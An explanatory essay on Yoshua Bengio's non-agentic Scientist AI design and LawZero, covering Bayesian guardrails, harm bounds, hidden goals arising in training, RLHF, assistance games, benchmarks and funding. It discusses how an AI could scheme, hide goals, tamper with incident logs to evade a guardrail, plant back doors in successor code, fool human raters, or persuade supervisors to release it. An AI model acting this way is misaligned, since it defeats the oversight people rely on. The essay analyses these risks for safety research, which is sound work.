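A proof in guaranteed safe AI is only as good as its world model, which people have to write or audit. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of ARIA's programme, wanted an AI to learn the model from data and keep many competing versions of it. This system, which he called Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and leave people or other software to act on the estimates. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

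Scientist AI resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, except that it has no measure for scoring actions. If someone asks whether a drug will lower blood pressure, it gives a probability and the reasons for it.

### A predictor without preferences

Bengio and colleagues published the design in February 2025. They argued that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of it. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would act only by reporting probabilities.

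Bengio and colleagues count a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program trained to estimate accurately whether a picture shows a cat or a dog has no preference between the two, but it would have one if its developer penalized mistakes about cats twice as heavily. By this definition, a language model that only predicts text has no goals, although it can imitate people who do. Reinforcement learning then typically gives it goals of its own, so Bengio and colleagues distrust both stages of mainstream training.

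Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories, which are short statements, in a form people can read, of what causes what. A neural network, called the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. Inference is usually harder than generating theories. It is easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet after rain, but estimating how likely it is to have rained when the grass is wet requires considering snow, sprinklers and everything else that wets grass.

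Separating the world model from the inference machine is supposed to save data. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing Go well takes a large network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became better than any human partly by training on games generated from the rules. A world model could likewise generate practice cases for the inference machine, including dangerous situations that are rare in real data. AlphaGo's developers already knew the rules, though, and Bengio and colleagues concede that this kind of method has generally done less well when the system has to learn the rules too.

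The system must also learn from human writing without accepting all of it as true or copying all of it. If the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", an ordinary language model learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would record as certain that somebody wrote the sentence, and treat its truth as one possible reason they did. Another might be the writer's hopes. A user could then ask how likely the claim itself is, and get a different answer from the one most people would give.

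Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this step contextualisation. It treats nearly every source as a record of what somebody said, and treats as fact only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements. For example, "Hello!" becomes the fact that a certain person said hello. Bengio and colleagues list what the step has to achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. An algorithm will be hard to write because an ordinary medical paper mixes measurements with its authors' opinions about them, and the software has to separate the two across an enormous body of text.

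### Averaging over theories

To weigh the theories, Scientist AI would use Bayes' rule. Let τ be a theory and D the data. Then

P(τ | D) ∝ P(D | τ) × P(τ).

The first factor is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The second, called the prior, is the theory's weight before anyone looks at the data, and it favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight.

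The system answers a question x by averaging over the theories:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(y | x, τ).

When two explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training does not reward a network for assigning probability to both. The network can assign all the probability to one and score just as highly.

Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers proposes deleting a database that seems unused. The company uses Scientist AI as a guardrail, set to block any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. Scientist AI finds three theories about the database.

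| Theory | Weight | Chance of serious harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an abandoned test copy | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Staff occasionally use it and could rebuild it | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| It is the only copy of some patients' records | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |
| Average | | | 0.0332 |

The average risk estimate is 3.3 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. About nine-tenths of that estimate comes from a theory that is probably false, and a system that relied only on the most likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1 per cent and allowed the deletion.

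New evidence can lift the block. The engineers check the logs and find that no program has read the database for a year. If this had a 90 per cent chance under the first theory, 30 per cent under the second and 1 per cent under the third, Bayes' rule changes the weights to about 0.893, 0.106 and 0.0007. The average risk falls to 0.24 per cent, so the agent may now delete the database.

The method fails if the system doesn't generate the right theory. Without the patient records theory, the other two would start with weights of 0.74 and 0.26, the average would be 0.34 per cent, and the guardrail would allow the deletion straight away. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor sight and an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all the theories that scientists have already proposed, so that it doesn't miss those. This should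 help more with questions about chemistry than with questions about what is stored on one company's servers.

Averaging also helps with vague instructions. If the company hasn't said whether losing a week of staff work counts as serious harm, Scientist AI can give some weight to each plausible reading, and the guardrail can block an action even if it is dangerous under only some of them.

### A bound on the harm

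If the database does hold the only copy of the records, the true risk is 60 per cent, and the average of 3.3 per cent is far too low. The guardrail still blocked the deletion, but it would have allowed it with a 5 per cent limit. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate that would not be lower than the true risk.

One thought experiment involves a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory of the world, though nobody knows which. If the members are equally credible, the safe course is to listen to whoever predicts the most harm. Warnings from less credible members should count for less.

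Their first result applies when every observation comes independently from the same unchanging source. For a proposed action x, the guardrail picks the cautious theory τ̃, which has the largest product of weight and predicted harm. Once there are enough observations,

P(harm | x, τ\*) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃),

where τ\* is the true theory. The reason is simple. With enough data the true theory has more weight than any other, so another theory can only have a larger product if it predicts more harm. For the database, the largest product is 0.03, which belongs to the patient records theory, so the guardrail uses that theory's estimate of 60 per cent. Unfortunately, the result shows only that some number of observations is enough. It doesn't give the number.

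An agent's observations are rarely independent anyway, since what it does now affects what it sees later. The second result allows for this. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk that any of the remaining theories predicts. If

α < δ × P(τ\*),

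where P(τ\*) is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true risk, however long the agent runs.

Suppose the three database theories began with equal priors of one-third and the company wants 95 per cent confidence. Then δ is 0.05 and α must be below about 0.017. The patient records theory has a weight of 0.05, so it stays, and the estimate is 60 per cent. Raising α to 0.1 would exclude that theory and lower the estimate to 1 per cent, just within the limit, but it would also lower the guaranteed confidence to about 70 per cent.

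The bound depends on some large assumptions:

- The true theory is among those the system considers, with a prior above zero.
- The system can calculate the weights and the predicted risks correctly.
- Somebody has said what counts as harm, and the data contain information about it.

The first assumption fails if the true theory is missing from those considered, as noted above. Even when the assumption holds, the true theory of anything complicated may have a tiny prior. If the prior is one in a billion, 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below one in 20 billion. The guardrail would then have to take into account warnings from some extremely unlikely theories, and might block nearly everything.

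Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten levers, each with a known set of features, and had to learn which features paid, with 1,024 possible theories. If a payment went above a certain level, the machine exploded and the game ended, so pursuing money led the agent towards harm. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves.

With a very small α, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every move, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected hardly anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The average had no explosions when the limit was strict. So in the one setting where both were tested, the cautious guardrail had no clear practical advantage over the simple average, even though only the cautious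 guardrail has a guarantee.

They also tested a guardrail that was given the true theory. It still allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent per move, because the risk accumulates over successive moves. Over 25 moves that each carry a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. The company's 1 per cent limit has the same problem, so a useful limit for one action has to be much lower than the risk the company would accept for the whole job.

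An agent could also tamper with the records. If the system learns about harm from an incident log, the theories "this causes harm" and "this causes an entry in the log" predict the same data as long as the log is accurate. The data cannot distinguish them until the log first fails, which may be too late. The cautious method would very probably keep both theories until then, so the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering if the developer has made it clear that tampering is itself a harm.

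### Three uses

Bengio and colleagues' first proposed use for Scientist AI is to help human scientists. It would generate theories that fit the existing data and then look for the experiment that best distinguishes between them. If two theories about a drug predict the same result in mice, for example, testing it in mice would not help scientists choose between them. People would run the chosen experiment, add the result to the data and start again. A guardrail would screen out dangerous or unethical experiments. AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins have already shown that AI can be very useful to science without being a general agent. However, an automated laboratory that runs experiments day and night may still be faster than one that waits for people.

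The second use is as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Developers could start soon by fine-tuning an existing language model to explain briefly what might go wrong with a proposed action. Bengio and colleagues regard that as a stopgap, since such a model has learned to imitate people and may have learned to deceive as they do. Later they would replace it with a Scientist AI trained from scratch.

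They also say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Otherwise the agent could find a harmful plan that the guardrail would classify as harmless. This could make safety very expensive, because a frontier developer would need two leading systems where its competitors need one.

The third use of Scientist AI is to help researchers find out whether a superintelligent agent can be built safely, and if so how. An ordinary agent might give an answer that serves its own goals, and it could hide a back door in the code it writes for its successor. Bengio and colleagues think humanity may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a dangerous one, in which case Scientist AI might be a step towards building agents.

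### Goals that arise in training

Researchers have long worried about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) pointed out that even a perfectly isolated oracle affects the world through its answers, and might persuade its supervisors to release it. They assumed that the oracle already had the goal of escaping, and proposed limiting what it could say, for example to a list of answers believed to be safe. Bengio and colleagues hope to keep an AI from developing that goal in the first place.

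Suppose a system forecasts bank failures. It publishes a 90 per cent chance that a certain bank will fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Rewarding the system for forecasts that come true would teach it to cause bank runs.

The 2026 design forbids rewarding the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. The developer trains it on a fixed set of data and may not choose between two finished versions by comparing how they performed in use. The bank's failure can still go into the data for a later model, as an event to explain.

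Bengio and colleagues call the property consequence invariance. Take any way σ of relabelling future events that leaves the past alone and doesn't change how likely the events are under the prior. If Q(y | x) is the probability that the predictor gives to y in situation x, it should satisfy

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right each turn, and the published prediction influences which way it goes. Because left and right are mirror images, an invariant predictor that pushes the counter to the right at −3 must push it equally hard to the left at +3. So even in this toy case, the rule excludes some goals, such as steering the counter towards +5 from both sides, and permits others, such as steering it towards zero, which is its own mirror image. A real predictor will break the rule through ordinary mistakes, so they require only the training to follow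 it. They admit that outsiders would find this hard to check.

A second difficulty with the bank example is that either forecast, "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive", may come true if it is published and customers believe it. The system could then influence events by choosing which forecast to give. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That removes the choice, but a regulator may need to know what will happen once the forecast is public. In the later design, separate software chooses between such answers using written safety rules that people can inspect.

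Training might also produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is less likely because a theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write, and so has a lower prior. They added that scheming would use computation that could have improved the predictions, much as Drexler had argued about services. I don't think the first argument is very strong. To predict people, the world model already needs a description of how someone pursues a goal, so a hidden goal might take only a few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this threat.

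The 2026 paper has a more careful argument. It groups all possible predictors by their loss, a number that measures how far their answers are from the correct Bayesian ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were 100 million, it could be as high as 10 per cent.

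Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require the predictor to underestimate danger either in a coordinated way across many questions or very badly. They argue that C is small because training never rewards such underestimates. Both arguments are about the design, and nobody has measured R or C on a trained system. Training does find extremely rare networks, such as those that can translate French, but it finds them because they lower the loss. It is still unknown whether some dangerous networks are easier for training to reach than other networks with the same loss. A network that predicts well by planning internally might be one of them.

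The argument also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, or interactions between several predictors. It assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false in an emergency ward. People also have to define which outcomes count as harmful. Bengio and colleagues note that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argue that theirs can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it.

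### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with unrestricted access to Scientist AI could turn it into an agent by writing a short program around it. The program would query Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next query and repeat. The program would then be pursuing a goal even though the predictor still has none.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in the original paper and suggested using a second copy of Scientist AI to check the first one's questions and answers, protecting the system from theft, and passing laws against dangerous uses. They also noted that asking for a plan can bring back some of the old dangers, even without any reward, because the plans most likely to succeed may include getting money or avoiding interruption.

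By 2026 they had made this kind of program part of the design. When the system needs to search the web or use a tool, ordinary code outside the predictor does it, and a guardrail checks each step. This is an improvement on a mainstream agent, whose goals may be somewhere in its weights, because an auditor can read the code to see its goal. However, the safety argument for the predictor doesn't extend to the agents that people build on it. The design also doesn't stop an owner from deleting the guardrail, and some owners will want to if tools tend to become agents for commercial reasons, as Gwern argued.

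Scientist AI therefore mainly protects against accidents. A careful government laboratory could use it with less worry that the system had hidden goals, but a careless company with the same weights could turn it into a running agent within days.

### Whether the inference can scale

Nobody can list every theory about the world, so the system has to approximate the average. Bengio's team planned to use generative flow networks, which learn to produce each candidate roughly in proportion to its weight, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one high-scoring candidate. In the database example, a well-trained flow network would produce the patient records theory about one time in 20.

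By early 2025, researchers had used such methods to find causal theories in particular fields. These theories were short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models to produce. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the methods had yet to be scaled up.

Scientist AI's designers have a good argument for their approach. Its training has one correct solution, so more computing power should bring the answers closer to it and make the system safer as it improves. They contrast this with experiments in which more capable mainstream models were more prone to deceive. But the argument describes what happens as computing power grows without limit. A real guardrail has a fixed amount, and it has to be accurate about rare and unfamiliar dangers, where an approximation is most likely to be poor. The later design therefore lets the system reason for longer or refuse to answer. A research institute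 can tolerate refusals more easily than a company, which will want to raise the limit on acceptable risk if the guardrail stops its coding agent ten times a day.

The ban on rewarding effects in the world may also make Scientist AI less capable. Frontier developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and much of the recent progress has come from the later stages of training. Scientist AI would have to reach similar capability by other means, and how much capability it would lose for the sake of safety will remain unknown until someone trains a large one.

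### A guardrail in a race

Even with a perfect guardrail, companies would still compete to build more capable agents. The guardrail might encourage this competition, because an agent that rarely causes serious harm is easier to sell. Each company would also set its own limit on risk, and could loosen it when a competitor did.

Bengio and colleagues answer that companies may build such agents regardless of advice, so it is better to have some protection ready at every stage. They also hope governments will agree more easily on rules for dangerous systems if people can get most of AI's benefits from safer ones. Davidad had a similar hope for guaranteed safe AI, but by 2026 ARIA thought timely agreement had become less likely.

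The two answers are in tension. If companies adopt only the guardrail, they get most of what they want from the proposal and have less reason to support a change of course. A working guardrail would still be worth having, but Bengio's main argument was that the mainstream path itself was too dangerous.

### LawZero from June 2025

Bengio announced LawZero on 3 June 2025. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he rejected the idea that the world must accept agents to get the rewards of AI, calling it a false choice. LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded, which became its operating partner.

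LawZero began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its backers included Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk) and Schmidt Sciences (a research funder set up by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt). Bengio planned to demonstrate the method starting from openly available models, then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

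The Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant in August 2025 for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero (2025) said the grant brought the total it had raised to over $35 million, but didn't give the amount. The foundation's involvement fits the first of the three uses, since LawZero presented the system as a way to help drug discovery as well as a safety measure.

By January 2026 LawZero had a board and an advisory council whose members included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Maria Eitel. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that Bengio, who had felt desperate about AI three years earlier, was now very convinced that people could build systems without hidden goals. He attributed the change to the new line of research rather than to any single discovery. He acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents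 because they expected quick profits and lower costs.

LawZero's main technical result since its launch is the formal safety case it published in July 2026. Ten of the paper's 16 authors gave LawZero as an affiliation, and the others came from Arb Research, Berkeley and Oxford. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), described the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". The claim depends heavily on those conditions, which include the two unmeasured numbers in the bound. The earlier bound, on the harm from an agent's proposed action, dates from 2024, before LawZero existed. The original design also predates LawZero, by several months.

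Later that month NVIDIA, whose chips many AI companies use to train their models, donated computing resources. Neither the amount nor the value is public. LawZero (2026) said the donation would be essential to training and evaluating the core components of Scientist AI at scale, so that work was evidently still to come. The safety case also contained no finished algorithm for contextualisation. By then LawZero had a detailed theory and the means to test parts of it, but no complete Scientist AI that outsiders could compare with a mainstream model.

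No frontier developer is known to have tested or used LawZero's work, though one could have tried it privately or borrowed from it unnoticed when building a guardrail from an ordinary language model. NVIDIA's gift shows goodwill from an industry supplier, but it is much weaker support than a developer placing Scientist AI between its own agent and its customers.

Bengio's appeal to AI companies has also become harder for them to accept. At the launch, he listed AI laboratories among the possible funders of a full-sized version. In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wanted companies and their employees to stop developing ever more capable systems.

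## Working systems and benchmarks: what the proposals could show

Before replacing its main design, a company would probably want to try the alternative and see how it scored. Bengio had no finished system or score to offer, and the other proposers were in a similar position. The table shows what is publicly known.

| Proposal | Working system outsiders could use | Score against mainstream models on a shared test |
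|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Only ordinary software that already fitted the description, such as Google Maps | None |
| AI services | None built to Drexler's plan, though commercial agents share some features | None |
| Open agency | None | None; Anthropic's internal test compared a subagent team with a single agent, but one lead agent kept control of the plan |
| Cognitive emulation | Partial: Tactics and an early version of CTAC | None |
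| Guaranteed safe AI | No certified system, though ARIA is paying for parts of one | None; the proof benchmark that ARIA cites scored mainstream models |
| Scientist AI | None | None; an early guardrail ran in a small game with ten levers |

Tactics came closest to a usable system, but it didn't make the programs built on it readable or bounded. LawZero lists an experiment that tested whether open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect changes to their own internal activity. These were ordinary language models, so the result doesn't show how well a Scientist AI would work.

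A proposal without scores may still be a good one, but its safety cost remains unknown.

### Training from human feedback

Researchers compared one safety-motivated method with mainstream systems, and it became standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) began with the difficulty of writing a reward for a task like scrambling an egg. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this difficulty to wider concerns about AI systems with the wrong objectives.

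Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, gives each clip a score r and predicts the choice:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Each real choice corrects the scores, and the program trains on the corrected reward while the person keeps judging new clips.

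On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match a program that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The best-known result was a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

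In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time.

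InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text. It was no less biased, though, and because it was better at following instructions, it produced far more toxic text than GPT-3 when explicitly asked to.

### Why an addition spreads more easily than a replacement

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT added 60, or less than 2 per cent, although Leike gave a higher estimate for development as a whole. If a replacement design needed as much computing power as GPT-3, its first full-sized trial would use about 60 times as much as the InstructGPT run, before anyone knew whether the design worked.

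An addition to an existing model can also be compared with the original, a baseline that a new architecture lacks. OpenAI could have gone back to the original GPT-3 if customers disliked the result. The comparison showed a gain, but the training also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some ordinary pretraining.

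A replacement for an existing model has to match everything the old model can do before customers notice its advantages. An addition to the model keeps those abilities, and the developer can apply it again to the next, more capable model. Customers could also see the improvement from human feedback in every answer, whereas a guardrail does nothing visible most of the time.

LawZero seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, and it might build an entirely new model later. But additions leave most of the original system in place. If the mainstream path produces models with hidden goals, as Bengio fears, human feedback does not remove the cause. It may even make the problem worse, because a model can earn a high rating by fooling the rater.

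### Machines that don't know what people want

At a 2024 event described in *AI Governance Day*, a report from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, Stuart Russell said that people cannot hope to write down an AI's objectives completely and correctly. His alternative, assistance games, leaves the AI uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to find out.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a formal model, with Russell as one of the authors. A human H and a robot R act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, and the robot starts with only a range of possibilities. Together they try to maximise the expected value of

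Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ),

where s is the state of the world, the two a's are their actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

In the paper's example, a person wants paperclips, worth 0.52 each to her, and staples, worth 0.48 each. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The action that would be best if she were alone is therefore not always the best one for teaching the robot, and a shared reward gives both players a reason to communicate.

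This setup is attractive for safety because the robot gains nothing by deceiving the human. Its reward depends on what she wants, even if she has been misled. Her corrections are useful as evidence of what she wants. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of this setup in which the human can only state preferences. In practice, though, training on human feedback rewards single answers that people rate highly, which gives a model little incentive to stay uncertain or ask a question.

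The difficulty was computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot only has to track the current state and its beliefs about θ, which makes the problem much smaller, but they warned that it might still be very hard to solve. Misgeneralisation also remains possible, since a network trained in an assistance game might behave helpfully there without reasoning about people's wishes.

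### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

For years researchers tried assistance games only on toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, a person builds a house in a small Minecraft world, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. They both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block.

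An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. When the researchers rewarded it just for its own blocks, with extra encouragement to place the right ones, it still built only about 7 per cent of the house. They warned that this kind of reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

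AssistanceZero separates predicting from choosing actions. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the person will do next. An AlphaZero-style search then uses both predictions to compare possible moves. In the same test, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house.

The researchers also compared it with assistants trained roughly the way companies train language models. They used a simulated builder that behaved similarly to real players.

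| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretraining only | 240 | 2% |
| Pretraining, then imitation of a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then tried AssistanceZero. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert player, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant was which. They rated the imitation assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If a person broke one wrong block, it would often break the others.

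Assistance games have a working system, which most of the other proposals lack, and anyone can download its code and models. The comparison with mainstream AI is weaker, because the imitation assistant learned from recordings of only nine sessions with a human helper. No version was trained on human feedback, since people can hardly judge whether a single step to the left was useful. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how to train a language model through assistance games, using simulated users with private goals.

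Researchers have since applied assistance games to language models in another way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds a procedure to existing models to estimate how much asking a question would improve the result. For example, a household assistant making breakfast might expect to satisfy someone's preferences at 60 points out of 100, and asking about milk might raise this to 80. If answering would take the person effort equivalent to 5 points, the assistant asks. If asking would raise the score only from 78 to 80, the assistant makes breakfast without asking.

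On ADAPT, a household planning test developed by other researchers, the procedure satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. The result gives assistance games a score on a shared test, but the procedure was added to mainstream models without changing their training.

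### What leaderboards count

Most agent leaderboards count finished tasks. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gives each model 18 attempts at research campaigns. GPT-6 Astra completed 72 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67 per cent, while a baseline that takes no action scored zero. Unlike that baseline, Scientist AI would give advice, but even perfect advice would leave a task unfinished if nobody in the test carried it out.

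In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), researchers gave two models 33 tasks whose decisive data had to come from new experiments, and refused every request to run one. Neither model passed any task. With the normal number of experiments, at least one agent passed 28 of them. This shows how much success depended on permission to act, since nobody can know the result of an experiment without running it. But in Bengio's plan people would run the experiments, and the test did not include this step.

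Bounded systems can score poorly on general leaderboards even when they do their intended job well. An insurer's system that handles only letters, and gets 99 per cent of them right, would score about 2 per cent on a leaderboard where letters make up 20 of 1,000 tasks. Its inability to plan a cyberattack would add nothing to that score, and would lower its score on a cybersecurity test.

Some benchmarks already suit non-agentic systems. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests how well models predict the results of real laboratory experiments. The best model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.478 with the actual results, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering, and longer runs brought no detectable improvement. A predictor that never acts could compete with agents on nearly equal terms. Rank correlation measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so a guardrail would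 also need a test of its probabilities. For example, about 3 in 100 of the actions it rates at 3 per cent risk should turn out to be harmful.

### A fairer test

A fair test would give every system a person to work with and measure how much of that person's time the finished job takes. The Minecraft experiment came close to this by counting the builder's actions. The test should also reward systems for asking good questions. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of coding assistants, records how often they ask the user questions and whether those questions are relevant. Some models that asked often also wrote code that passed more tests.

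Benchmarks should also count serious harms. Suppose an agent finishes 720 of 1,000 tasks and causes serious harm in five, while a more cautious system finishes 600 and causes no harm. A leaderboard that ranks systems by finished tasks would put the agent first. But the cautious system gives up 120 finished tasks to avoid five serious harms, or 24 tasks per harm, so a user willing to give up more than that would prefer it. Users will disagree about how many tasks avoiding a harm is worth, so the test should publish both counts.

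Testers can run the same agent with and without a guardrail, count the harmful actions the guardrail stops and the harmless ones it blocks, and measure the delay it adds. For a bounded system, they should hire people to try to make it exceed its limits. They should give all the systems the same budget, or at least publish each system's budget.

### Whether early prototypes are a fair demand

Requiring benchmark scores early can penalise foundational research. Nine years passed between the formal model of assistance games and a version people could try in a complex setting. A funder who insisted on competitive results in 2018 would have stopped the work. Today's tests may also miss the main danger. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that improving current models doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones. A design meant for those problems could look like a waste of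 effort until they appear.

This is a good reason not to demand a frontier-sized prototype, but a weaker one for accepting no measurements at all, because early tests can be small. The 2017 work on human feedback used simulated robots and old video games, but it tested the new part of the method and had a baseline that other researchers recognised.

How much testing a proposal needs also depends on what it claims. A theorem needs its proof checked, and a benchmark adds little. But LawZero says that Scientist AI involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is a prediction about trained systems. Researchers could start to test it by comparing a small version with an ordinary model of the same size, both trained on the same few thousand chemistry results.

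## Funding beside frontier spending

Two small chemistry models would cost little to train, but a design that could replace a leading general model would cost far more. Only Conjecture, ARIA and LawZero are known to have had substantial money to build one of the alternative architectures. Karnofsky and Drexler didn't ask for any because neither had a project to fund.

### What each side had to spend

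Conjecture reportedly raised about $10 million in 2022. It named its investors, including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software company GitHub, but didn't publish the amount. ARIA has £59 million of public money, which also pays for mathematics and software tools.

Bengio expected LawZero's first $30 million to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). That is $20 million a year for an organisation that then had 15 staff, and the money would have run out around December 2026. Three months before that, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The new money is for researchers, an office in Berlin and LawZero's own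 computing infrastructure in Canada.

The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that developing a leading mainstream system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers rarely disclose their total research spending, but Anthropic had to disclose some of its own in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and up to $0.64 billion to provide free access to Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* therefore estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

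OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in March 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 after their first-quarter results. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total at $720–740 billion after the third quarter.

| Money | Date | Amount | In US dollars | Source |
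|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, venture capital | 2022 | $10 million | 10 million | Unofficial reports |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, whole budget | 2024–2027 | £59 million | 78 million | Ammann |
| LawZero, raised from donors | By August 2025 | Over $35 million | 35 million | LawZero |
| LawZero, promised by Canada and Germany | September 2026 | Up to C$300 million | 216 million | LawZero |
| One leading system from scratch | 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | 300–900 million, as a working range | *International AI Safety Report* |
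| Anthropic, computing for training, research and internal use | January–June 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | 5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI, one funding round | March 2026 | $122 billion | 122 billion | Nairametrics |
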